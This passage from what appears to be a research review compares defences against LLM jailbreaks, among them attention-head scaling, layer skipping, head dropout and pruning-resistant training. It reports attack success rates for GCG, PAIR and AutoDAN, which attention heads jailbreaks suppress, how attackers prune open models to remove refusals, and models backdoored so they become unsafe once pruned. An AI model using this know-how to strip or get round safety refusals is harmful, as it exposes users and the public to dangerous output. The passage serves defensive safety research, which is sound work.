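Arai and colleagues first ranked the heads and then decided what to do with them. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues jointly choose which heads to change and how to change them, because the best heads may depend on the kind of change.

Each selected head gets a multiplier for every token in the prompt. If $\tilde q$ is the head's query vector at that token, rescaled to a standard size, the multiplier is

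$$\alpha = \exp\!\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d_h}} + b\right)\right],$$

where training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$ separately for each head. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so $\alpha$ stays between 1/5 and 5. The method can make a head up to five times weaker or stronger, but it can't silence one. If the expression in the inner brackets is −1 on one prompt and 1 on another, the same head is scaled by 0.29 on the first and by 3.4 on the second.

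The method also learns a score for each head, which it uses to choose the heads to scale. At every training step, it adds random noise to the scores so that training tries different combinations of heads. It then scales only the heads with the highest totals, by default 20% of all heads. A hard cut-off has no useful gradient, so the training algorithm updates the scores as if a softmax had made the selection.

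Training has three stages. The first learns multipliers for all the heads, the second learns the multipliers and the selection together, and the third fixes the selection and refines the multipliers. All three minimise the same loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is low when the model finds the target answer $y$ likely for the prompt $x$. For harmful prompts, the target is a refusal in the model's own usual wording. For harmless ones, it is the intact model's answer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method learns only about 26,000 numbers for the selected heads.

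Obidov and colleagues trained it on either 30 or 120 examples, half of them harmful. The harmful half was split equally among plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. With 30 examples, training took about a minute on average.

### Results on nine kinds of prompt

The main test used 2,115 new harmful prompts, 235 of each kind. Besides the three kinds used in training, there were PAIR prompts and five more kinds that come from gradient-based searches: AutoPrompt, UAT, GBDA, PEZ and GCG-M, a version of GCG that fits one suffix to many requests and models. The WildGuard classifier judged the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 525 of 540. For over-refusal, Obidov and colleagues used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. These are the results before and after training on 30 examples, with their attack rejection rates converted to attack success rates:

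| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% → 0.4% | 7.6% → 13.2% | 53.1 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 38.3% → 7.9% | 18.0% → 17.6% | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 56.8% → 8.4% | 4.0% → 4.4% | 63.5 → 64.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.2% → 0.2% | 10.8% → 10.8% | 50.4 → 48.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 14.2% → 0.1% | 2.8% → 4.4% | 72.2 → 72.7 |

With 120 examples, average attack success fell further, from 3.4% to about 1%, but average over-refusal rose from 10.1% to 13.0%, compared with 8.6% for the intact models.

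The Vicuna result is notable because pruning helped the smaller Vicuna models moderately at best. The larger Vicuna already refused nearly all the plain harmful requests in this test, so AttentionSwitch had existing refusal behaviour to strengthen. AttentionSwitch also trains directly towards refusals, which Wanda does not. A model with light safety training may therefore be able to resist jailbreaks through its attention heads, even if ordinary pruning doesn't reveal this ability.

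Obidov and colleagues compared AttentionSwitch with four other defences trained on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates the weights, and LoRA-SFT trains small additions to the attention output projections. DDPO adds a learned vector to the input of one layer. *ASGuard* (2025) scales selected heads with fixed factors, one for each channel of a head's output. The averages over the five models, with 30 training examples, are:

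| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary requests answered | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 57.7 |
| AttentionSwitch | 3.4% | 97.7% | 10.1% | 57.7 |
| SFT | 3.9% | 24.6% | 81.6% | 32.4 |
| LoRA-SFT | 4.4% | 67.6% | 32.7% | 41.8 |
| DDPO | 4.0% | 91.2% | 12.2% | 55.4 |
| ASGuard | 20.5% | 97.8% | 11.7% | 57.5 |

AttentionSwitch has the best overall balance, but some of the baselines were weak. SFT reduced four of the five models to about 24% on MMLU, roughly what guessing would score on its four-option questions. Fine-tuning on 30 examples doesn't have to ruin a model, so gentler settings would probably have made SFT a stronger baseline. ASGuard is meant to patch one known weakness at a time, such as harmful requests rephrased in the past tense, so nine unrelated kinds of prompt are a hard test for it. None of the baselines was a pruning method.

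### Attacks aimed at the defended model

Obidov and colleagues also reran GCG and PAIR against the defended models, which few of the pruning studies clearly did. For this test they trained AttentionSwitch on plain harmful requests and harmless ones only. They tested the same training setup on the fixed prompts as well, so it is possible to see how much an attacker gains by adapting:

| Model | GCG, fixed prompts | GCG, rerun | PAIR, fixed prompts | PAIR, rerun |
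|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 7.2% | 28.5% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 5.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.7% | 9.8% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 10.6% |

With AttentionSwitch, average attack success across all ten comparisons rose from about 5% on fixed prompts to about 15% when the attack could adapt. The same two attacks succeeded about 41% of the time on the intact models, so AttentionSwitch still blocked most of them. The exception was Llama-3.1, where PAIR almost never succeeded on the fixed prompts but succeeded 21.7% of the time when rerun, not far below the intact model's 28.5%.

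These figures can't be used to correct the results of pruning studies that replayed old prompts, because the gap varies with the method and the model.

The tests assume an attacker who can only send prompts. The multipliers are separate from the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Removing weights at least forces that person to retrain the model or find the original file.

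### Fixed and prompt-dependent factors

Obidov and colleagues also tried factors that stay the same for every prompt. Scaling a head by a fixed factor is equivalent to scaling its block of $W_O$, so this variant comes much closer to a permanent edit of the attention projections. They tested it with heads chosen together with the factors and with heads chosen beforehand. All versions scaled 20% of the heads and used 30 training examples:

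| Choice of heads | Factor | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | – | 28.8% | 8.6% |
| Together with the factors | Varies with the prompt | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| Beforehand | Varies with the prompt | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Together with the factors | Fixed | 17.1% | 11.4% |
| Beforehand | Fixed | 19.2% | 11.0% |

The best fixed factors achieved a little less than half of the reduction in attack success. Making the factors depend on the prompt helped much more than choosing the heads jointly, which improved the result by only two to four points.

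The benefit of varying the factors by prompt differed widely between models. In Llama-3.1, fixed factors reduced attack success to 1.9%, close to the 0.4% achieved with prompt-dependent factors. In OpenChat, fixed factors left it at 43.7%, compared with 8.4% for prompt-dependent factors. A permanent edit to the attention heads may therefore be enough for some models but not others. Llama-3.1 started with far fewer successful attacks than OpenChat, but Vicuna and Gemma-3 also did fairly well with fixed factors. Three of these four models started with attack success below 25%.

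Even the fixed version does not test removal, because it can amplify heads, which zeroing weights cannot do. Obidov and colleagues do not report how many heads they strengthened or weakened. Amplification could be essential, since *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* presents evidence that attacks work by suppressing particular heads, and deleting other heads would not directly restore them. The fixed version also scales heads only while the model processes the prompt, whereas an edit to $W_O$ would also apply while the model generates its answer.

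Restricting the fixed factors to 0 and 1 would turn the experiment into a search for heads to prune. The selection procedure already exists, and the training takes minutes. If the result stayed near 17%, pruning whole blocks of $W_O$ would achieve most of what a fixed edit can. If it went back towards 29%, the benefit would depend on amplifying heads or on weakening them without removing them.

The number of heads scaled also affects attack success. Scaling 1% of them by varying factors left the average attack success rate at 22.4%, while scaling 10% lowered it to 6.8% and scaling 20% lowered it to 3.4%. Scaling all the heads was less effective than scaling 10% or 20%, at 7.7%. Arai and colleagues needed to change less than 1% of the heads in LLaMA-2, but they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from refused requests, which is a much stronger intervention than scaling.

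On average, two training runs shared about 74% of their selected heads, compared with 20% expected by chance, so the selection reflects something consistent in the models. Obidov and colleagues did not test a random 20% of heads, so their results don't show how much better the selected heads work than random ones.

(They also tried a separate factor for each channel of a head. This blocked about as many attacks but raised average over-refusal from 10.1% to 12.7%.)

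### Skipping layers that react to jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) uses a cruder method that skips the layers in which a given prompt looks most like a jailbreak.

To score the layers, they ran labelled jailbreak and harmless prompts through the model and collected each layer's outputs in a three-dimensional array $\mathcal{X}$, with one dimension each for prompts, token positions and features. They approximated this array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

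$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r.$$

The vector $a_r$ holds one number for each prompt, measuring how strongly the prompt shows pattern $r$. The vectors $b_r$ and $c_r$ describe the pattern across tokens and features, and $\circ$ multiplies every combination of the vectors' entries. Each prompt thus has 20 numbers per layer, and a logistic regression trained on these numbers classifies prompts as jailbreaks or harmless.

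When a new prompt arrives, the method projects its features $x$ at each layer onto the learned patterns, the columns of a matrix $W$, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}z + b), \qquad z = W^{\top}x.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability $p$. If $p$ exceeds 0.7, one version of the method skips the whole layer, including its MLP, and the other skips only the attention output. Skipping only the attention output has the same effect as zeroing the layer's entire output projection, but only for that prompt.

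Kadali and Papalexakis tested both versions on 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless ones. When whole layers were skipped, 22 jailbreaks succeeded and 94 harmless prompts received proper answers. When only attention was skipped, the counts were 39 and 92. They conclude that whole-layer outputs capture more of the computation behind jailbreaks than attention does alone.

This conclusion is hard to assess because the researchers counted truncated, repetitive and incoherent answers to jailbreaks as successful defences, and did not report how many there were. Skipping both an MLP layer and an attention layer damages the model more than skipping an attention layer alone, so it could block more jailbreaks just by producing more incoherent answers. They also did not report a success rate for the same 100 jailbreaks with no layers skipped.

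Most of the benefit may come from the classifier rather than from the choice of layers to skip. The classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in every model tested. If it rarely reacts to harmless prompts, almost any disruption it triggers will affect mainly jailbreaks, whichever layers are skipped. Skipping the same number of random layers whenever the classifier reacts would show whether the flagged layers matter. If random layers worked as well, it would be simpler to refuse any prompt the classifier reacts to. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt are easy to separate does not necessarily cause jailbreaks.

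The prompts were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules. Many of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked repeated such instructions throughout the text. The prompts included no GCG or PAIR attacks, and no attacker tried to avoid the classifier.

### A model without safety training

Kadali and Papalexakis tested the bypass on an "abliterated" Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model with its refusal behaviour removed. They chose it because an ordinary chat model refuses many jailbreaks anyway, which would make it hard to tell how much the bypass contributed.

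This choice rules out the explanation that skipping layers worked by strengthening refusal. The model had already lost most of its refusal behaviour, so skipping layers probably interfered with the harmful answers themselves. Orgad and colleagues also removed refusal in some of their tests before measuring the effect of their pruning.

It does not show what would happen in an aligned model, where refusal might also depend on the skipped layers. If the classifier flagged the few consecutive blocks in which Orgad and colleagues located refusal, skipping them could turn a refusal into a harmful answer or nonsense. Answers to harmless requests could also get worse, especially when the requests use role-play and so resemble a jailbreak.

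The defence has little practical value for the abliterated model itself, because anyone who wants a harmful answer from that model can ask for it directly. The classifier learned to recognise jailbreak prompts, and the tests did not include plain harmful requests. Finding out whether the method is useful would require running the ordinary chat model with and without the bypass, on both jailbreaks and plain requests, and counting refusals, harmful answers and broken answers separately.

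### Calibration and explanations after removing attention layers

Models can lose whole attention layers permanently and still do well on ordinary tests. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models, one at a time. They started with the layers that changed their input least, as measured on ordinary web text, and these were mostly late in the model. They did not test jailbreaks or refusals. The table gives accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions:

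| Model | Intact | 8 layers removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 76.3% | 74.2% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.5% | 80.6% | 78.1% | 56.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.9% | 79.8% | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 83.5% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 80.5% | 73.5% | 63.5% | 54.2% |

The first three models each have 32 attention layers, so removing eight took out a quarter of them with little effect on accuracy. Removing MLP layers does much more harm. In earlier results that Tropeano and colleagues cite, removing eight attention layers from Mistral lowered its average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight MLP layers lowered it to 53.4%. This supports the suspicion that the whole-layer bypass blocked more jailbreaks than the attention bypass because it did more damage to the model.

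Accuracy counts only whether the model's preferred answer is right. A model can keep the same preferred answers while becoming much more or less sure of them. Tropeano and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bins by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{l=1}^{10}\frac{|B_l|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_l)-\mathrm{conf}(B_l)\bigr|.$$

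Here $B_l$ is the set of answers in bin $l$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with 80% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero. If pruning then raises its confidence to 95% without changing any answer, accuracy stays at 80% but the calibration error becomes 0.15.

Removing attention layers worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The effect was consistent in the Llama and Mistral models, while the Qwen models sometimes became better calibrated on sentiment tests. In 30 of the 40 combinations, calibration also fluctuated as more layers were removed, in ways that accuracy did not reflect. A pruned model with a good benchmark score could therefore mislead someone who relies on its confidence, such as a doctor deciding whether to check its suggestion.

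The other hidden drawback concerns explanations of the model's answers. LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate which words in a prompt led to an answer. If an explanation is faithful, deleting the words it ranks highest should lower the model's confidence, and keeping only those words should leave its confidence nearly unchanged. Tropeano and colleagues measured both effects.

Explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. For example, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest reduced Llama-2's confidence by 0.282 on average before eight attention layers were removed and by 0.112 afterwards. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to 76.5%, a change that could be due to chance. The highlighted words matched human annotators' choices about as well as before, so an explanation could look just as convincing while reflecting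 the model's behaviour less accurately.

Part of this decline may come from the measure, because both tests depend on the model's confidence. A model that becomes less confident overall will show smaller drops when words are removed. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that methods such as Wanda may behave differently. The jailbreak studies did not report calibration, but Wang's pruned LLaMA-2 models are public, so anyone could measure theirs with the same multiple-choice tests.

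## Evidence that refusal depends on a few attention heads

The strongest objection to pruning attention projections for safety is that refusal depends on them. Pruning the wrong weights could remove that protection, which may be why LLaMA-2 became easier to jailbreak at 30% attention sparsity. The risk is greatest if refusal depends on only a few heads, because even light pruning could then damage them. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) gave early evidence that it does. Most heads had little effect on safety when removed, but a very small number had a large effect. Even Vicuna, which refuses relatively little, had heads whose removal made it less safe.

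### Early heads that jailbreaks suppress

Yin, Han and Li studied what happens to such heads during a successful jailbreak. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (ICML 2026), they compared harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbreak versions of the same requests, which the model answered. The jailbreaks came from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot prompting, and few worked. About 10,000 attempts per model gave 378 usable pairs of refused and answered requests for LLaMA-2 7B Chat, 176 for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Llama 3 70B, so the results for the largest model are preliminary.

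For each head, they measured how strongly its output pushed the model towards refusing at the end of the prompt. Among the heads that reacted differently to harmful and harmless requests, some behaved the same under a jailbreak, some pushed less towards refusal, and some pushed more:

| Model | Heads examined | Unchanged by jailbreaks | Suppressed | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
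| Llama 3 8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,728 | 200 | 62 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, over 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, and most of the strengthened heads were in layers 5 to 12, counting from zero. Weakening a few of the suppressed heads made the models answer harmful requests they normally refuse, while weakening random heads had a much smaller effect.

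The exact number of heads in each group is not very informative because it depends heavily on the cut-off. Yin and colleagues counted a head as changed if its outputs on plain and jailbroken requests overlapped by less than half. Llama 3 8B has 7 suppressed heads if the cut-off is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and 45 if it is 0.6. They argue that their main conclusions hold across this range. The sample deliberately includes only the 2% to 4% of attacks that worked on these two models, so the analysis could miss heads that matter for other attacks.

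### Middle heads that keep responding

A successful jailbreak weakened the refusal signal in the middle layers but did not remove it. The signal's average strength fell from 0.397 to 0.222 in LLaMA-2 and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama 3 8B. The models complied even though 56% and 72% of the signal remained, respectively. Yin and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak bypasses the model's recognition of harm but leaves much of it intact.

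They attribute part of the remaining signal to the strengthened heads. Suppressing these heads during a jailbreak lowered the signal by a further 18% in LLaMA-2 and 14% in Llama 3 8B. Most of the signal therefore came from elsewhere, possibly including the MLP layers, which they did not analyse. They also did not test suppressing random heads, so some of the drop might have come from disturbing any group of that size.

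It is also unclear whether these heads respond to harm itself. Yin and colleagues traced each head's activity back to particular words and found that the words of the harmful request had similar, small effects on the suppressed and strengthened heads. The words of the jailbreak template, however, lowered the suppressed heads' activity by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' activity by about the same amount. The strengthened heads may therefore be reacting mainly to text that looks like a jailbreak, in which case a harmless role-play could activate them too.

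A detector built on the surviving signal uses a broader set of heads to flag harmful prompts, without any training of the model. With Llama 3 8B, it reached an average F1 score of 0.888 on ten datasets, compared with 0.880 for the WildGuard classifier and 0.797 when the model's own refusals served as the detector. (F1 penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, and its best value is 1.) But like the model itself, the detector often flags harmless prompts that contain alarming words. On OR-Bench, it correctly passed only 41.8% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 32.9% for the model's own refusals.

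### What this implies for choosing layers to prune

Careless pruning looks riskiest in the first few layers, because a few heads there seem to strongly influence refusal. Pruning the middle layers could instead erase the signal that survives a jailbreak, which a defence or monitoring system would need to catch the attack. Head scaling, by contrast, can leave the middle heads unchanged or amplify them.

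These results also don't show that the later layers are safe to prune. Yin and colleagues stopped at layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2 and layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. Orgad and colleagues found refusal concentrated in a few consecutive blocks, which in the Qwen models were between the middle and upper layers.

Wanda could unintentionally damage refusal heads, because a head that reacts mainly to harmful requests may activate only weakly on ordinary web text and so lose most of its output weights. It is easy to check whether this happened in LLaMA-2 at 30% sparsity by comparing how many weights each head lost.

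### Whether removing the heads removes refusal

In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), switching off the heads ranked most important for safety reversed almost none of three chat models' refusals. This result seems to contradict both the 2024 work and Yin and colleagues' results, but the experiments differ in ways that matter for pruning.

The largest difference is in what happened to the heads. Yin and colleagues did not switch them off. They pushed their outputs in the direction opposite to refusal, whereas a pruned or masked head contributes nothing in either direction. Suppose that the early heads contribute 2 units towards refusal on a plain harmful request and −1 under a jailbreak, and that the rest of the model contributes 2 units in both cases:

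| Early heads | Total on a plain request | Total under a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 1 |
| Removed | 2 | 2 |
| Pushed against refusal, to −1 | 1 | – |

If the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 1.5, pushing the heads against refusal makes it answer a plain harmful request, but removing them does not. Removal would also block the jailbreak, which works by turning those heads negative. If the model needs a total of 3 to refuse, removing the heads makes it comply with everything. The two findings can therefore both be true, and whether pruning helps or hurts depends on how much of the refusal signal comes from outside these heads. Yin and colleagues did not report zeroing the suppressed heads and then running both plain and jailbroken requests, which would settle the question for their models.

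The two studies also ranked heads differently. *Attention Is Where You Attack* ranked them by how strongly they attend to the safety instructions in the system prompt. A head can attend to those instructions without contributing much to refusal, so the ranking may have missed the heads that matter most. The paper's preferred explanation is that other heads and the MLP layers make up for the missing ones.

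The test was also small, with 50 harmful requests per model. The intact models refused between 39 and 50 of them, and at most one refusal changed in any model. One change in 39 is compatible with a true loss of up to about 13% of refusals at the 95% confidence level. The judge looked for refusal phrases, a method that can overcount refusals. The requests also contained no jailbreaks, and a model that has lost some of its safety heads might still refuse plain requests but be easier to jailbreak.

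In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off attention heads in four chat models and found that safety declined sharply. They removed up to 200 of roughly a thousand heads, while *Attention Is Where You Attack* removed at most 20. They also chose the heads separately for each prompt, which permanent pruning cannot do, although the same heads came up repeatedly in LLaMA-2.

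Unlike the others in that experiment, Qwen 7B increasingly apologised and claimed not to understand the question as it lost more heads. Such answers rose from 4% of the total with 100 heads removed to 46% with 200. They begin with "I'm sorry", so a judge that searches for refusal phrases would count them as refusals and wrongly indicate that pruning had restored the model's safety.

### Disagreement about where safety sits

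Researchers have located the important heads of LLaMA-2 7B Chat in quite different layers. Huang and colleagues found them in the middle and upper layers, but describe the 2024 work as finding them mainly in early layers. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) points to layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27.

The disagreement is probably partly because studies measure different things. Removing an early head changes the input to every later layer, so it can have a large effect even if the head doesn't produce a refusal signal. A late head can carry a strong refusal signal but only pass on a decision made in earlier layers. Both would count as safety heads under some definition, but pruning them would have different consequences.

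The problem extends beyond attention heads. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested four methods for finding the part of a model responsible for safety. Three gave regions with only low to moderate overlap, and the fourth found no such region. The overlap shrank further when the parts that ordinary tasks also need were removed. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that most of the top-ranked weights for harmful answers also mattered for ordinary answers. The 2026 paper presents its result as a problem with the methods' consistency and does not rule out that they can work in particular settings.

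Some heads work against refusal. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, removing certain heads from LLaMA-2 raised the attack success rate on all the datasets tested, and removing certain others lowered it. The paper interprets the second group as helping the model continue text it has started. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Removing a small share of these heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. Pruning attention therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, but helpful and harmful removals can lie close together, and the methods for telling them apart don't yet agree.

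### Protecting the units that safety depends on

The simplest reply to the objection is to identify the units that safety depends on and leave them unchanged. In 2024, researchers who described safety alignment as superficial froze such units while fine-tuning a model, and the model kept its safety while learning new tasks. A pruning method could likewise exclude those units from the weights it may remove.

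Sparing the units that refusal depends on from pruning protects a model only as well as the search identifies those units. If two calibration sets give two different regions, a pruning method that spares one may still damage the other. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* also raises the possibility that other units could take over a frozen region's function. A list of protected units could therefore be unnecessary in some models and insufficient in others, and the only way to tell is to test refusals after pruning.

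### Training that spreads safety over more heads

Another reply is to change the model so that no small group of heads matters so much. Huang and colleagues do this with attention head dropout (AHD), which switches off random heads while the model trains on refusals. At each training step, the output of head $h$ becomes

$$O_h' = \frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,O_h,$$

where $m_h$ is 0 with probability $\beta$ and 1 otherwise. They set $\beta$ to 0.5, so in a layer with 32 heads about 16 are off at any step, and the others count double to keep the total at its usual size. A refusal that relies on a few particular heads fails at many of these steps, and training pushes the model towards refusing with whichever heads happen to be on.

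The training data were 256 harmful instructions with the model's own responses, and ordinary instructions with its usual answers. Dropout applied only to the harmful ones. All heads are on when the finished model runs, so it costs nothing extra to use. These are the shares of harmful answers under four attacks, before and after training, followed by over-refusal on OR-Bench:

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal |
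|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

(AutoDAN-GA and AutoDAN-HGA are two versions of AutoDAN, SI-GCG is a stronger version of GCG, and the adaptive attack searches at random for prompts that make a compliant answer likely.)

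Unlike most of the pruning methods, AHD left over-refusal almost unchanged. MMLU scores changed by about one point at most. Harmful answers fell more than in any of the pruning experiments, but this would be weaker evidence if the attack prompts were optimised against the original models and only replayed against the trained ones. The table also compares AHD with the original models rather than with models that had the same extra training without dropout. Some of the improvement could therefore come from further refusal training alone.

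As Huang and colleagues removed heads from the trained models, harmful answers increased much more slowly than they had in the original models. Since masking a head has the same effect as zeroing its block of $W_O$, a model trained this way should also tolerate pruning of the output projections better. Huang and colleagues did not test Wanda or any other method that removes scattered weights.

### Training that keeps refusal working after removal

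*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who download an open model and prune it to stop it refusing. Its method works on channels of the MLP layers, not on attention heads, so it is relevant to attention pruning only as a test of the general idea.

They train on pairs of requests. For the harmful request in each pair, they switch off a set of channels linked with refusal, and the model has to refuse without them. For the harmless request everything stays on, and the model has to match the answers of a frozen copy of the original. The combined loss is

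$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}},$$

where the first term is low when the partly disabled model refuses and the second is low when its harmless answers stay close to the original's.

After the training, they selected the channels to remove again, as a real attacker would. Across ten models, Mask2Shield reduced the number of successful attacks on 313 harmful prompts from 80–279 to 1–44, depending on the model. SafeNeuron, a competing method that freezes the safety channels during training, left 20–270, according to its own published figures. SafeNeuron did slightly better on Gemma 7B, where 23 attacks succeeded, compared with 30 for Mask2Shield.

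The choice of channels to switch off made nearly all the difference. These are the successful attacks out of 313 for three models under different versions of the training:

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 253 | 236 | 260 |
| No channels off | 220 | 120 | 225 |
| Random channels off | 209 | 103 | 217 |
| Safety channels off | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Safety channels off, no harmless-answer term | 0 | 1 | 4 |

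The last row shows why the harmless half of each pair is necessary. Without it, the models used refusal wording in response to 73, 45 and 27 of 100 school mathematics problems, and with it they never did.

AHD seems to work even though it drops heads at random, while choosing channels at random failed. AHD draws a new half of the heads at every step, so each important head is off about half the time, whereas a single random set of a few thousand channels contains few of those that refusal depends on. The tests also differ. Huang and colleagues tested mainly with jailbreak prompts, and Ying and colleagues tested with plain harmful requests after pruning, so neither result carries over to the other kind of attack.

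The training lowered some models' scores on GSM8K, from 33.2% to 26.5% for Gemma 7B and from 90.2% to 88.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Attacks can also fail because a model no longer writes valid text. When Ying and colleagues removed 10% of the channels from a defended Llama 3.2 1B, only 16 of 313 attacks succeeded, but a second model judged none of the 313 answers to be valid text. When they removed 2%, all the answers were valid and 11 attacks succeeded, which is better evidence of protection. The main results for the ten models don't include a count of valid answers.

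### Pruning a downloaded model

All of this assumes that the model's developer was honest. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can release a model that appears safe but becomes unsafe once its user prunes it with a standard method such as Wanda. Safety tests on the original are therefore little evidence that the pruned copy is safe, and anyone who prunes a model, whether to save memory or to make it harder to jailbreak, has to repeat them on the pruned version.
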